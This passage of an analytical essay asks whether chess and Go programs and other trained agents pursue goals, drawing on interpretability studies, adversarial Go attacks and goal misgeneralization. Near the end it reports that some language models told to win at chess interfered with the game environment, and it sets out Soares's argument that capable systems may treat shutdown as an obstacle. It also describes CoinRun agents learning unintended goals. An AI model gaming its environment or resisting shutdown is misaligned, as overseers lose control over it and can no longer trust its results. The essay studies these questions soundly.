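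Either way, a record-trained program that beats everyone in its records need not be playing to win.

### The same network before and after training on wins

The cleanest comparison comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted 57% of expert moves. They then copied the network, weights included, and trained the copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself.

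The two kinds of training are remarkably similar on paper. For each move a in a position s, they change the weights in proportion to

imitation: ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂(weights)

winning: ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂(weights) × z

In the first line, a is the human expert's move, and the change always makes it more probable. In the second, a is a move the network itself played, and z is +1 if it went on to win that game and −1 if it lost. Multiplying by z makes the change depend on the result of the game, so a move from a lost game becomes less probable.

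The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The original network's structure and starting point allowed much stronger play, but imitation had not produced it. Silver and colleagues describe the second stage as adjusting the network "towards the correct goal of winning games". Part of the 80% may come from how the networks picked their moves. The copy picked moves at random according to their probabilities, and if the original did too, it would have played some of its less likely moves, including bad ones. Training on wins tends to concentrate the probability on one move, so the copy would have suffered less from this. Playing the most probable move each time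 might have narrowed the gap, as it did for the chess networks that learned from weak players.

A later experiment also suggests that predicting the play of people who want to win is a different skill from winning. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), trained one network to predict expert moves and another, AlphaGo Zero, purely by self-play. The first was better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

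Yet the imitating network worked better in the full AlphaGo program than the copy that could beat it. AlphaGo's search gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the policy network assigns it, so a move with a probability of 0.2 starts with ten times the bonus of a move with 0.02. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume that the imitating network worked better because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins favours the single best one. A search that spends nearly all its time on one move has little chance to discover that another is better.

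AlphaGo used the imitating network to suggest moves. To judge positions, it learned to forecast the result of a game by training on games that the network trained to win had played against itself. These forecasts helped the program more than forecasts based on the imitating network's play.

An imitating network can be part of a program that plays to win. The network suggests moves that a human expert might make, and the search explores their consequences and compares the likely results. The network alone does not make this comparison. Adding the same kind of search to Maia made it worse at imitating human players.

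### A network that copies Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues trained their strongest network on Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances, not on people's moves, so it had few human mistakes to copy. It belongs neither with the programs rewarded for winning games nor with those that imitate human players.

Oddly, though, the network sometimes draws or even loses a game it had all but won. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate, and the researchers recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning, so the network rates mate in three and mate in five equally. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but played a line that took five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning line and switch to another on the next move. Samuel's checkers program had the same trouble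 winning with two kings against one.

The researchers' remedy was to use Stockfish again, letting it pick the move when the network gives each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish confirms this. This weakness may also be one reason the network's rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. People tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs usually make their opponents finish the game.

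The network plays toward positions that Stockfish would rate as likely wins. Until the game is nearly over, this is almost the same as playing to win. Near the end the two differ, and the network follows Stockfish's estimates. It still doesn't play like Stockfish, which, unlike the network, can tell a short mate from a long one.

### Whether the aim belongs to an imagined player

Murray Shanahan and other AI researchers have suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, when a chatbot writes "I want to help you", the wish belongs to the character, much as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. Applied to chess, this would mean that Chess-GPT produces moves for an imagined player who wants to win, without wanting to win itself.

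This reading explains the experiments well. A good actor can play a weak character, and Chess-GPT plays badly when the game so far suggests weak players. Maia-2 plays at whatever rating it is given. The reading also fits a language model that writes out a whole game by itself, since the model has to supply moves for two players who are each trying to win, one of whom may be much weaker. AlphaZero also plays both sides in training, but it plays both as well as it can.

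One objection is that the imagined player does not exist, so it cannot find any moves. Any working out of what wins has to happen in the network, and the effect on the opponent is the same, whether the aim belongs to the network or to the imagined player. An actor can play a surgeon without operating on anyone, but an actor who had to play a grandmaster convincingly in a real game against a real opponent would have to find a grandmaster's moves.

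A defender can accept this and still insist on the difference. An actor who works out how to win because the part requires it will work out how to lose when the part changes. A desire to stay in character, if the actor has one, explains both performances, while a desire to win explains only the first. Similarly, a network trained on game records might really steer towards a win when predicting some players but not others. This fits what happened when Karvonen changed Chess-GPT's estimate of skill, and it fits history-based theories, on which such a network aims at most to match its records.

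Large general-purpose language models are harder to judge. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had learned mainly by predicting text, reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of their chess puzzles. Developers now also train such models extensively with rewards for completing tasks, so a current model's success when asked to win a game is weak evidence of what prediction alone can produce.

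An experimenter could test the two readings directly on a model like the one Noever and colleagues trained, whose game records begin with the result. The experimenter would start a game with "0-1", the code for a win by Black, and let the model choose White's moves against an ordinary opponent. A model that plays to win should play White as well as it can regardless of the code, whereas one that plays the part of someone in a recorded game should start to lose.

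## Whether learned networks look ahead to the outcomes they favour

When a hand-coded program such as B in the stone game searches, we can watch it compare outcomes. Any such comparison in a policy network is harder to see, because the network runs a position through a fixed series of layers once and returns its move probabilities. It might recognise a good move from the pattern on the board, as an experienced player spots a fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once). Or it might work out, within those layers, what would happen after the move.

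Whether a network looks ahead matters most to people who think a goal needs an explicit representation. A network that only recognises patterns is like program A with a much longer rule. If a network picks a move because of a checkmate two moves later, it does part of what program B does, and these people have more reason to credit it with a goal.

### Three ways to look inside a network

Probing uses a small classifier to decode information from a network's activations, as in the Othello and Chess-GPT studies. Here, the probe's target is a future move. A probe may succeed even if the network does not use the information.

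Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information it holds. Researchers run the network on two nearly identical positions, then rerun it on the first, replacing the activations in one part of the network with those from the second. If the network's choice changes, that part held information about the difference between the positions, and the choice depended on it.

In ablation, researchers switch off part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero. Almost any damage can make a network play worse, so they also switch off comparable parts to see whether the effect is unusual.

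### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to Leela's policy network, without the search that Leela normally adds. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests a Leela network on positions where recognising patterns would probably not be enough. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line at least three moves long, counting each side's moves separately. They removed the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving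 a rook to h4.

For the patching, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the main network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they swapped activations one square and one layer at a time. Swapping those on the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) greatly reduced the probability of the right first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting that probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and any square they had changed, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only 37%. So the network's decision to move the knight depended on information stored on a square that the rook had not yet reached.

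The researchers also found parts of the network that seem to carry this information. Attention heads move information between squares, and one of them often linked the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that link, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or worse in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, so blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, for example, should hide what a rook would do there. Such blocks had at least that large an effect in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines.

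Given the first move, a probe on the trained network predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

These results come from hard puzzles that the network solved, so they do not show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines, as B does.

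According to Jenner and colleagues, the network learned by predicting the results of searches that an earlier Leela model had run. Butlin denies that copying a reinforcement learner in this way makes a system an agent. If he is right, a network can look ahead and still lack a goal because of how it was trained.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined later moves in the same network's lines of play. A probe could still predict the seventh move's landing square, though with low accuracy. The fifth move was important when the opponent's fourth move captured the piece that had just moved, but barely so when the fifth move itself recaptured on the fourth move's square. A general-purpose search procedure would not normally depend so heavily on the pattern of captures.

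Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square where one line's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as one would expect if it compared the two. But Cruz concludes that these methods cannot settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

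*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes rival moves largely separately. For each of the network's top two moves, the paper listed the 100 internal features that most affected it, and the two lists overlapped by only about 7% on average. Separate processing is compatible with search, since program B also scores its lines one by one. But the network may then compare moves only in the last step, which turns the scores for all moves into probabilities. Every policy network has that step, including program C, so it is poor evidence of a goal.

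A stronger network also need not look further ahead. Maia-3, a recent member of the Maia family, imitates human players at whatever rating an operator sets. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2500 and measured which of the network's eight layers most affected its choice of move. The influence shifted to later layers for every kind of move he measured, including blunders. If the later layers served to look further ahead, the shift should have been larger for longer mates. The shifts for mates in one, two and three exceeded the shift for the best alternative move by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, which are too close to tell apart.

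### Checkmates that the network finds and then drops

Look-ahead doesn't always determine what a network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed that Leela's network sometimes finds a mate but doesn't play it. They used the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and read off the move it would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. They filtered puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had and collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 45.6% of them, the best line ended in checkmate.

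The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square affected it in the same way as before, and a probe could decode that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the network's preference among moves had changed. The best line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

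To find out why, the researchers scored each layer's preferred moves with terms from an old handcrafted Stockfish evaluation, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers increasingly favoured safety. The researchers then shifted the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

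Neither the network's value output nor its training supports the claim that it wants safety more than a win in these positions, although that claim does describe its moves. The value output forecasts the result, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move played. Without search, this forecast has no effect on the choice of move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the right move. If the positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so its moves were failures by the standard of its training.

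This caution also usually helps the network win. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network dropped the solution only at the last step of the final layer, yet that layer raises its playing strength from 1670 to 2268. Caution seems to be a proxy for winning, as mobility was in Shannon's formula, and it fails in positions made to reward sacrifices. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network, which gave a mate in one a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed one of White's own pawns, which seemed to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They attribute the missed mate to features concerned with defence.

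A nervous human player may also see a sacrifice, distrust it and play safe, and nobody would conclude that she didn't want to win. The comparison fails for a mate in one, because a player who had seen it and wanted to win would have no reason for caution. In the network alone, nothing guarantees that a mate found in one layer will outweigh a preference for safety added in another. It is hard to say what the network wants in these positions because no single ranking of outcomes decides its move. The full program comes closer to having such a ranking, since its search compares forecasts of the result, and with enough search Leela does solve forgotten puzzles.

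### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of a plan inside a learned network comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level impossible to solve. The networks in these studies learned from rewards, with no built-in search or model of what their moves would do.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square, their probes could decode whether the network would push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some with longer ones when the original route was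 blocked. Forcing the network to stand still for five steps made the decoded plans more accurate.

The researchers then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added activations that stood for never using the short route and for starting down the long one. When they added these in the last layer, the network walked the long way round in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random activations of about the same size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels.

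*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that such a network sometimes goes in circles before making a move it cannot undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it circles.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in grids of activations that match the board. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box on that square will go right. Fixed weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths reduced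 the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that a learned program can pursue a goal by reasoning internally. Their case is stronger than the one for chess because the network represents the target squares and builds its plans backward from them. Someone who requires a represented goal could reasonably accept "this box on that target" as one.

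The network's goal differs slightly from what the training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 of reward for each step, but the numbers in the grids do not record how long a path is. The network tends to take the shorter route because a shorter path connects to the target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. In Cummins's terms, the network executes a preference for short routes without representing it. The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

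### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

A program with a built-in search can fail in a way that casts doubt on whether it aims to win. KataGo, an open Go program trained by self-play much as AlphaZero was, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Amateurs beat this opponent easily, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo's search made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

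Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. The improved program held off the original opponent, but Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further and it won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three kinds of repair:

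- Later versions of KataGo had trained for longer on ring positions. A new opponent beat one of them in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another beat a still later version in 56% of games with a larger ring, even though KataGo was searching heavily.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that KataGo had used, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting.
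- They replaced the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

Because the fault persisted when the design changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. If a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots, its games are unlikely to reveal them.

### Missing aim or limited skill

KataGo's forecasts suggest that it lost these games because it misjudged its position, rather than because it didn't want to win, even though a novice can learn to avoid the trap. For most of a losing game it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and the forecast often collapses only one move before the ring falls. Its search favours moves with good forecasts, so it was still choosing moves by how likely they seemed to win. In intentional terms, KataGo wanted to win and falsely believed that its stones were safe. This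 description predicts both its ordinary strength and its behaviour in the trap, while saying that it wanted nothing, or wanted to lose, predicts neither.

More search also makes KataGo harder to beat, which would be odd if it lost because it lacked the aim of winning. The extra search looks further ahead for a win and sometimes finds the danger in time.

The losses weaken the claim that KataGo wants to win in the behaviourist sense, which requires steering round obstacles. A human who had lost a ring of stones this way would be wary in the next game. KataGo's weights are fixed, so it keeps losing to the same trick, like Fabre's first wasp with her cricket. Further training on one kind of ring did not protect it from slightly different ones. KataGo steers towards a win against nearly every opponent, but not against one built to find its weaknesses. If wanting comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky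 and Soares hold, these failures mean that KataGo wants to win to a lesser degree, but not that it doesn't want to at all.

KataGo's failure is a plain case of limited skill, since it misevaluated the position and chose its move on that basis. Leela's forgotten puzzles need a different explanation, because Leela's network usually predicted a better result for the right move but played another.

### Looking ahead without seeking a win

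A spectator at a chess match may work out that a knight sacrifice leads to mate without caring which side wins. A network that represents the rook's arrival on h4 similarly need not represent the mate as a goal. It might be predicting what a strong player, or an earlier Leela's search, would do next. Leela's network was trained to make such predictions, and the experiments on it are compatible with this explanation.

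To show more, researchers would need an equivalent of reversing B's terminal values, altering a few activations so that the network still found the mate but steered away from it and towards being mated itself. Patching the third move's square does not do this, because it disrupts the information about the line and does not show how the network values that line.

Lin and colleagues found features that could be a starting point. One is active when the network's value output is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. But these features reflect how good the present position is, which the network has to represent for its value output whether or not it uses that information to choose a move. Researchers have come closer in Sokoban, since the network's plans start from the target squares as well as from the boxes. A target square is also much easier to find in a network than a win at chess,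 because it has a fixed place on the board, while checkmate can happen almost anywhere.

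## What exactly a program aims at, and whether the aim extends beyond the board

A spectator who says that a Go program wants to win may predict the result correctly but many of its moves wrongly. Go players compete for points, mainly by surrounding territory, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Most people still try to increase a lead, but AlphaGo often let its lead shrink.

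### Points that AlphaGo gave away

Chouard, an editor at Nature, watched AlphaGo play the top professional Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Chouard reported that the program sometimes made moves that lost material because it was maximising its chance of winning, whereas people tend to maximise territory. If one plan had an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and another had a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points, AlphaGo would choose the second, while a player trying to maximise the average margin would choose the first. Assuming that either plan loses by 10 points when it fails, the first gains 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points on average, and the second only about 1.4.

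AlphaGo gave up some points for safety, but it also lost points through careless moves that did not make its win any safer. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who commented on its games against itself, often saw the winning side enter the last twenty moves with a lead of 1½ or 2½ points and finish half a point ahead.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace such moves to a reward that records only who won. They model a player's chance of winning as

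chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

Here the lead is the expected final margin, and β is larger when that expectation is more certain. If β is 1, a player 10 points ahead has a 99.995% chance of winning, and still has a 99.91% chance after throwing away three points. A player one point ahead has a 73% chance, and the same mistake cuts it to 12%. The forecast therefore differs greatly between good and bad moves in a close game, but when the game is nearly decided, the difference may be smaller than the network's forecasting errors.

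In these endgames, AlphaGo is better described as preferring moves with a higher chance of winning and being indifferent between moves whose chances look the same. "It wants points" predicts its play badly, and "it wants to win" is true but predicts only that it will stay ahead. The indifference was partly coded, because programmers gave every win the same value, and partly learned, because the network's learned forecasts hardly change once the game is decided.

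One of AlphaGo's strangest sacrifices does not fit this explanation. In the fifth game against Lee, it gave up a whole group of stones that many commentators had expected to cause Lee serious trouble. AlphaGo was not comfortably ahead. *Challenge Match*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, puts its estimated chance of winning at 56% some thirty moves earlier and reports that the sacrifice barely changed the estimate. Two moves later, AlphaGo played in another corner. That move would have failed before the sacrifice, but now Lee's best answer would have brought the dead stones back to life. The estimate soon rose above 70%. The sacrifice may have been worth it, though Fan and colleagues also think AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. The steady estimate shows that AlphaGo did not evaluate the exchange as a loss, but that evaluation could have been wrong.

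Lee's supporters had also wondered whether AlphaGo was "afraid" of ko fights, in which players repeatedly recapture a single stone and have to make threats elsewhere in between. Such a fear should have given Lee an advantage in these fights, but he started several in the third game and never got the upper hand. Chouard quotes one of AlphaGo's developers as saying, "Well, we've settled that one."

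### Changing what counts as a good win

KataGo's developer gave it a slightly different aim. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes that the program "secondarily optimizes for score", so it has a reason to prefer the larger of two certain wins and the smaller of two near-certain losses. This helps in handicap games, where one player starts far behind. A program that considers only its chance of winning has almost no basis for choosing between moves when every move seems to lose. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, optimizing for score lets it find strong moves from a great disadvantage, which other programs of AlphaZero's type do poorly.

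Both AlphaGo and KataGo want to win, in the loose sense, and they behave differently only when the result is nearly settled. KataGo learned to forecast the score, but the difference in behavior comes from a programmer's decision to make its search use that forecast.

Morandin and colleagues made a program play for points in another way. Their program, SAI, forecasts its chance of winning for any number of bonus points, and its search can use the forecast for an imaginary score instead of the real one. A player who is 10 points ahead but evaluates moves as if the game were level will keep trying to gain points. At the most extreme setting, they write, the program "would always believe to be in a perfectly balanced situation" and would greedily maximise its score. SAI can be described as wanting points, or as wanting only to win while wrongly believing that the game is close, and both descriptions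 predict the same moves. Its designers achieved the effect by changing what looks like a belief, and the network still learned only from who won.

### Leela's aimless moves in won positions

A chess program has no points to throw away, but it can take longer than necessary to win. In 2020 the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* described how Leela outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame and then, in winning endings, gave up pieces for nothing. It played properly only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was near, which a player can claim after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The writer joked that Leela seemed to be torturing its opponent. In another thread, *Leela endgame training?*, a user complained that Leela played in a "completely aimless manner" in one of the simplest endings, with only three pieces on the board, even though it had access to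 endgame tables.

These are users' reports, not controlled tests, but the cause is the same as with Samuel's checkers program and the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Leela scored winning moves nearly the same. A table that records only which positions are won does not help, because it also gives every winning move the same score.

"Leela wants to checkmate its opponent" therefore predicts the wrong moves for most of such an ending. "Leela wants to torture its opponent" predicts the delay, but it suggests that Leela prefers longer games, which nothing in its training rewarded. The simplest description is that Leela wants to win and does not care when. This also explains why its play improves as the fifty-move limit approaches. A draw is then possible, so its forecasts for good and bad moves differ again.

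A defender of Leela could say that it was doing nothing wrong, because tournaments award one point for a win however long it takes. On this view, anyone who wants shorter wins should play a variant that awards more points for them, and the spectator was wrong to assume that Leela shared a human player's wish to finish the game.

The indifference has a limit, because a program that drifts too much will sometimes fail to win. Mate with a bishop and a knight can take thirty moves by each side, which is too deep for an unguided search. If Leela played aimlessly in such endings during training, some games would end in draws. Its network would then learn to give lower forecasts to positions far from mate than to positions near it, and the search could follow the rising forecasts. Leela can thus learn something like a preference for progress, but only as strong as it needs to avoid draws.

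In the thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, a user suggested adding a tiny bonus for shorter wins, perhaps a thousandth of a point, to break ties between winning lines without affecting other decisions. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a related solution from Leela Chess Zero's developers, a "moves left head". This extra output predicts how much longer the game will last, so that the search can take the shorter route to a win. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgames, lists it among the additions not in AlphaZero. The network learns to make this prediction from its games, but people decided that a shorter game should count as better.

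### Stockfish's contempt for draws

Older versions of Stockfish had a setting called contempt, which made a draw count for less than an equal position. Suppose contempt puts a draw at −0.2 pawns, and Stockfish can either repeat moves and draw or play on in a position it scores at −0.1, which is slightly worse than its opponent's. It plays on. With contempt at zero, it would take the draw.

Knowing that a program "wants to win" isn't enough to predict whether it will accept a draw or risk losing for a chance to win. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. If a draw is worth −0.1 instead, the program will prefer a gamble with a 46% chance of winning and a 54% chance of losing, which is worth −0.08. To predict its moves, the description must add that the program would rather accept slightly unfavorable odds than draw.

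The setting's name, "contempt", suggests a belief about the opponent instead. A minimax search assumes good replies, so it undervalues playing on against someone who is likely to make mistakes. A high contempt setting partly corrects for this. But Stockfish did not have to detect that its opponent was weak. Users could set the number themselves, and a high value would affect its play in the same way against a stronger program. The difference in play was entirely coded, and a user could remove it in a few seconds.

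### The agent that ran past the coin

In the cases so far, people could learn what the program favoured by reading its scoring rules. Training can also produce an aim that nobody chose. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. The agent became good at the game, and anyone watching would have said that it wanted the coin.

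The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin on the way. If it had wanted the coin but lacked skill, it should have tried to reach it and failed. A desire to reach the end of the level predicts the agent's behaviour both before and after the change, while a desire for the coin predicts only what it did in training.

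Many goals fit any set of moves, and watching the agent in the original levels could not have shown whether it aimed to go right or to get the coin. It received the same reward either way. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much better at getting it. The agent had learned the wrong goal from a coincidence in the levels, although neither the programmers nor the reward had specified that goal.

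The same researchers found similar results in other games. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze still went to the corner when they moved the cheese. Another agent learned to collect keys and open chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected more than it could use. GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up a useless key in a maze, seems to have behaved similarly.

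In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network from the maze experiments and found that it pursued several goals, depending on the situation. Sometimes it went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, so it is an oversimplification to say that it had learned one wrong goal. They also identified eleven channels (grids of activations that match the maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing these activations, they could partly control where the agent went. This result also fits the view that a goal needs an explicit representation, since the network contained something that represented the cheese and influenced its choice of route.

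On Butlin's account, the CoinRun agent still had the goal of getting the coin, but knowing this would not help anyone predict where it would go next.

### The overturned board

Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2023 that an AI's ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting, in the behaviourist sense of steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. He gave chess as a modest example. A program that wins no matter how its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmating its opponent, as though it had that as an inner goal. Soares treated the difference between this and more ambitious wanting as one of degree.

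One commenter objected that a chess program does not want to win even in this sense. If someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces around or refuses to make the program's moves for it, the program does nothing, because it does not represent the game as something happening in the real world. The commenter argued to Soares that if a chess program counts as wanting something, then knowing that an AI wants something does not help us predict how it will behave in the world, and if it does not count, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

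A chess program does not react when someone knocks over the pieces, partly because it usually receives only a position or a list of moves, and neither changes when the pieces fall. A person playing chess by post would also do nothing if a child knocked over the opponent's board in another city, and nobody would conclude from this that the person did not want to win.

Swapping the pieces is a harder case, because the operator can tell the program about it. Suppose the program is winning as White, and the operator swaps the colours of all the pieces and enters the new position. The program will now play the losing side as well as it can. A person who wanted to win would protest, but the program has no preference for keeping the good position it had built up. It steers towards a win from the current position for whichever side it is given, so even "it wants to win this game" slightly overstates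 the aim.

Someone replied to the commenter that the program does want to win, but only within the space where it operates. Its training and inputs limit what it can learn about and come to value. This seems right, and it gives a reason to reject the commenter's choice. If Stockfish wants to win in this narrow sense, we can infer a lot about its chess moves but nothing about what it would do if someone reached for the power switch. The claim is useful as long as whoever makes it also says where it applies.

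If the domain is made small enough, every failure falls outside it. One could then say that program A in the stone game wants to win within the original rules, that KataGo wants to win against opponents who do not know the ring attack, and that a stopped clock wants to show the right time within one particular minute. To avoid this, someone has to fix the domain before looking at the failures. The rules of the game are a natural choice. By that standard, KataGo's losses to the ring attack count against it because every move was legal, but an overturned board does not because overturning it is not a legal move.

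Programmers can extend what a program takes into account beyond the board. Match programs, for example, manage their thinking time, which they can do because people supply the clock, a part of the match rules, as an input. Leela Chess Zero's developers expected better time management to be one use of its forecast of how many moves were left in a game.

A program given an action from outside normal play may use it in unexpected ways. The programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that worked out from a recording of human play which numbers in a video game's memory should go up, then searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris, where falling blocks eventually fill the screen, the program paused the game when it was about to lose and left it paused. Pausing was one of its possible moves, and it prevented the loss. Expecting the program to play Tetris well would have been a mistake, but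 someone who expected it to avoid the screen on which it has lost could have predicted the pause. In the discussion of Soares's argument, another commenter cited this program to argue that the easiest way never to lose at chess is never to play.

### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares for a different reason. A system may be good at answering the question "Which action would get the most of X?" without wanting X, and it may answer equally well when asked about Y. Christiano agreed that wanting can be defined so that such a system wants whatever people ask it for, as long as it suggests good plans and adapts them to obstacles. But then people can change what it wants by asking for something else.

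This matters because Soares warned that a system good at overcoming obstacles may come to treat the people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. Christiano thought this argument needs a stronger kind of want, one that people cannot simply choose or test. In his view, Soares's argument gets much of its force by moving from the weak sense to the strong one. It starts with a system that wants to complete the task by definition, and concludes that the system will undermine its makers' safety measures, as something with wants of its own would.

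A defender of Soares replied that people can first agree that success at long tasks goes together with wanting, and then ask separately whether the wants will be visible and easy to control. Visible, controllable wants would be good news, but they would still be wants. Including people's lack of control in the definition of wanting would only confuse the discussion.

Both sides are partly right about Program B. It wants the last stone in the weak sense, and someone can make it want the opposite by changing its terminal values. Its search procedure works equally well for either aim, so only the whole program, with its terminal values in place, favours one. Christiano's opponents made a similar point about language models. A model may have no aim of its own, but a larger program can steer towards an outcome by repeatedly prompting it for the next step. Christiano's warning still applies to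 chess programs. The fact that they steadily pursue checkmate is no evidence that they would resist a change of goal, because nothing in an ordinary chess program represents such a change or could prevent it.

Soares had also allowed that a system may come to want something other than what it was trained to pursue. CoinRun supports him on that point. Langosco and colleagues chose the coin as the goal and rewarded the agent for reaching it, but the agent learned to pursue something else. This is a problem for anyone who relies on being able to choose a system's goal.

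### Language models told to win at chess

A general language model can play chess, write a poem or help someone lose to a child on purpose, depending on what the user asks for. The aim of winning comes from the instruction, so nobody has to edit a terminal value to change it. This fits Christiano's picture of a want that people can change with a new request. How far the aim extends beyond the board depends on what else the model knows and can do. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, found that some models told to win at chess interfered with the game instead of playing it.

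An ordinary chess program could not do this, because its only outputs are chess moves. These models found ways to win outside the board. An observer who assumed that they wanted to win by the rules would have expected only better or worse chess moves, while the assumption that they wanted the game to end in a recorded win predicts the interference. Such a system can notice and use events outside the game, so the overturned board is no longer a good objection to saying that it wants something.

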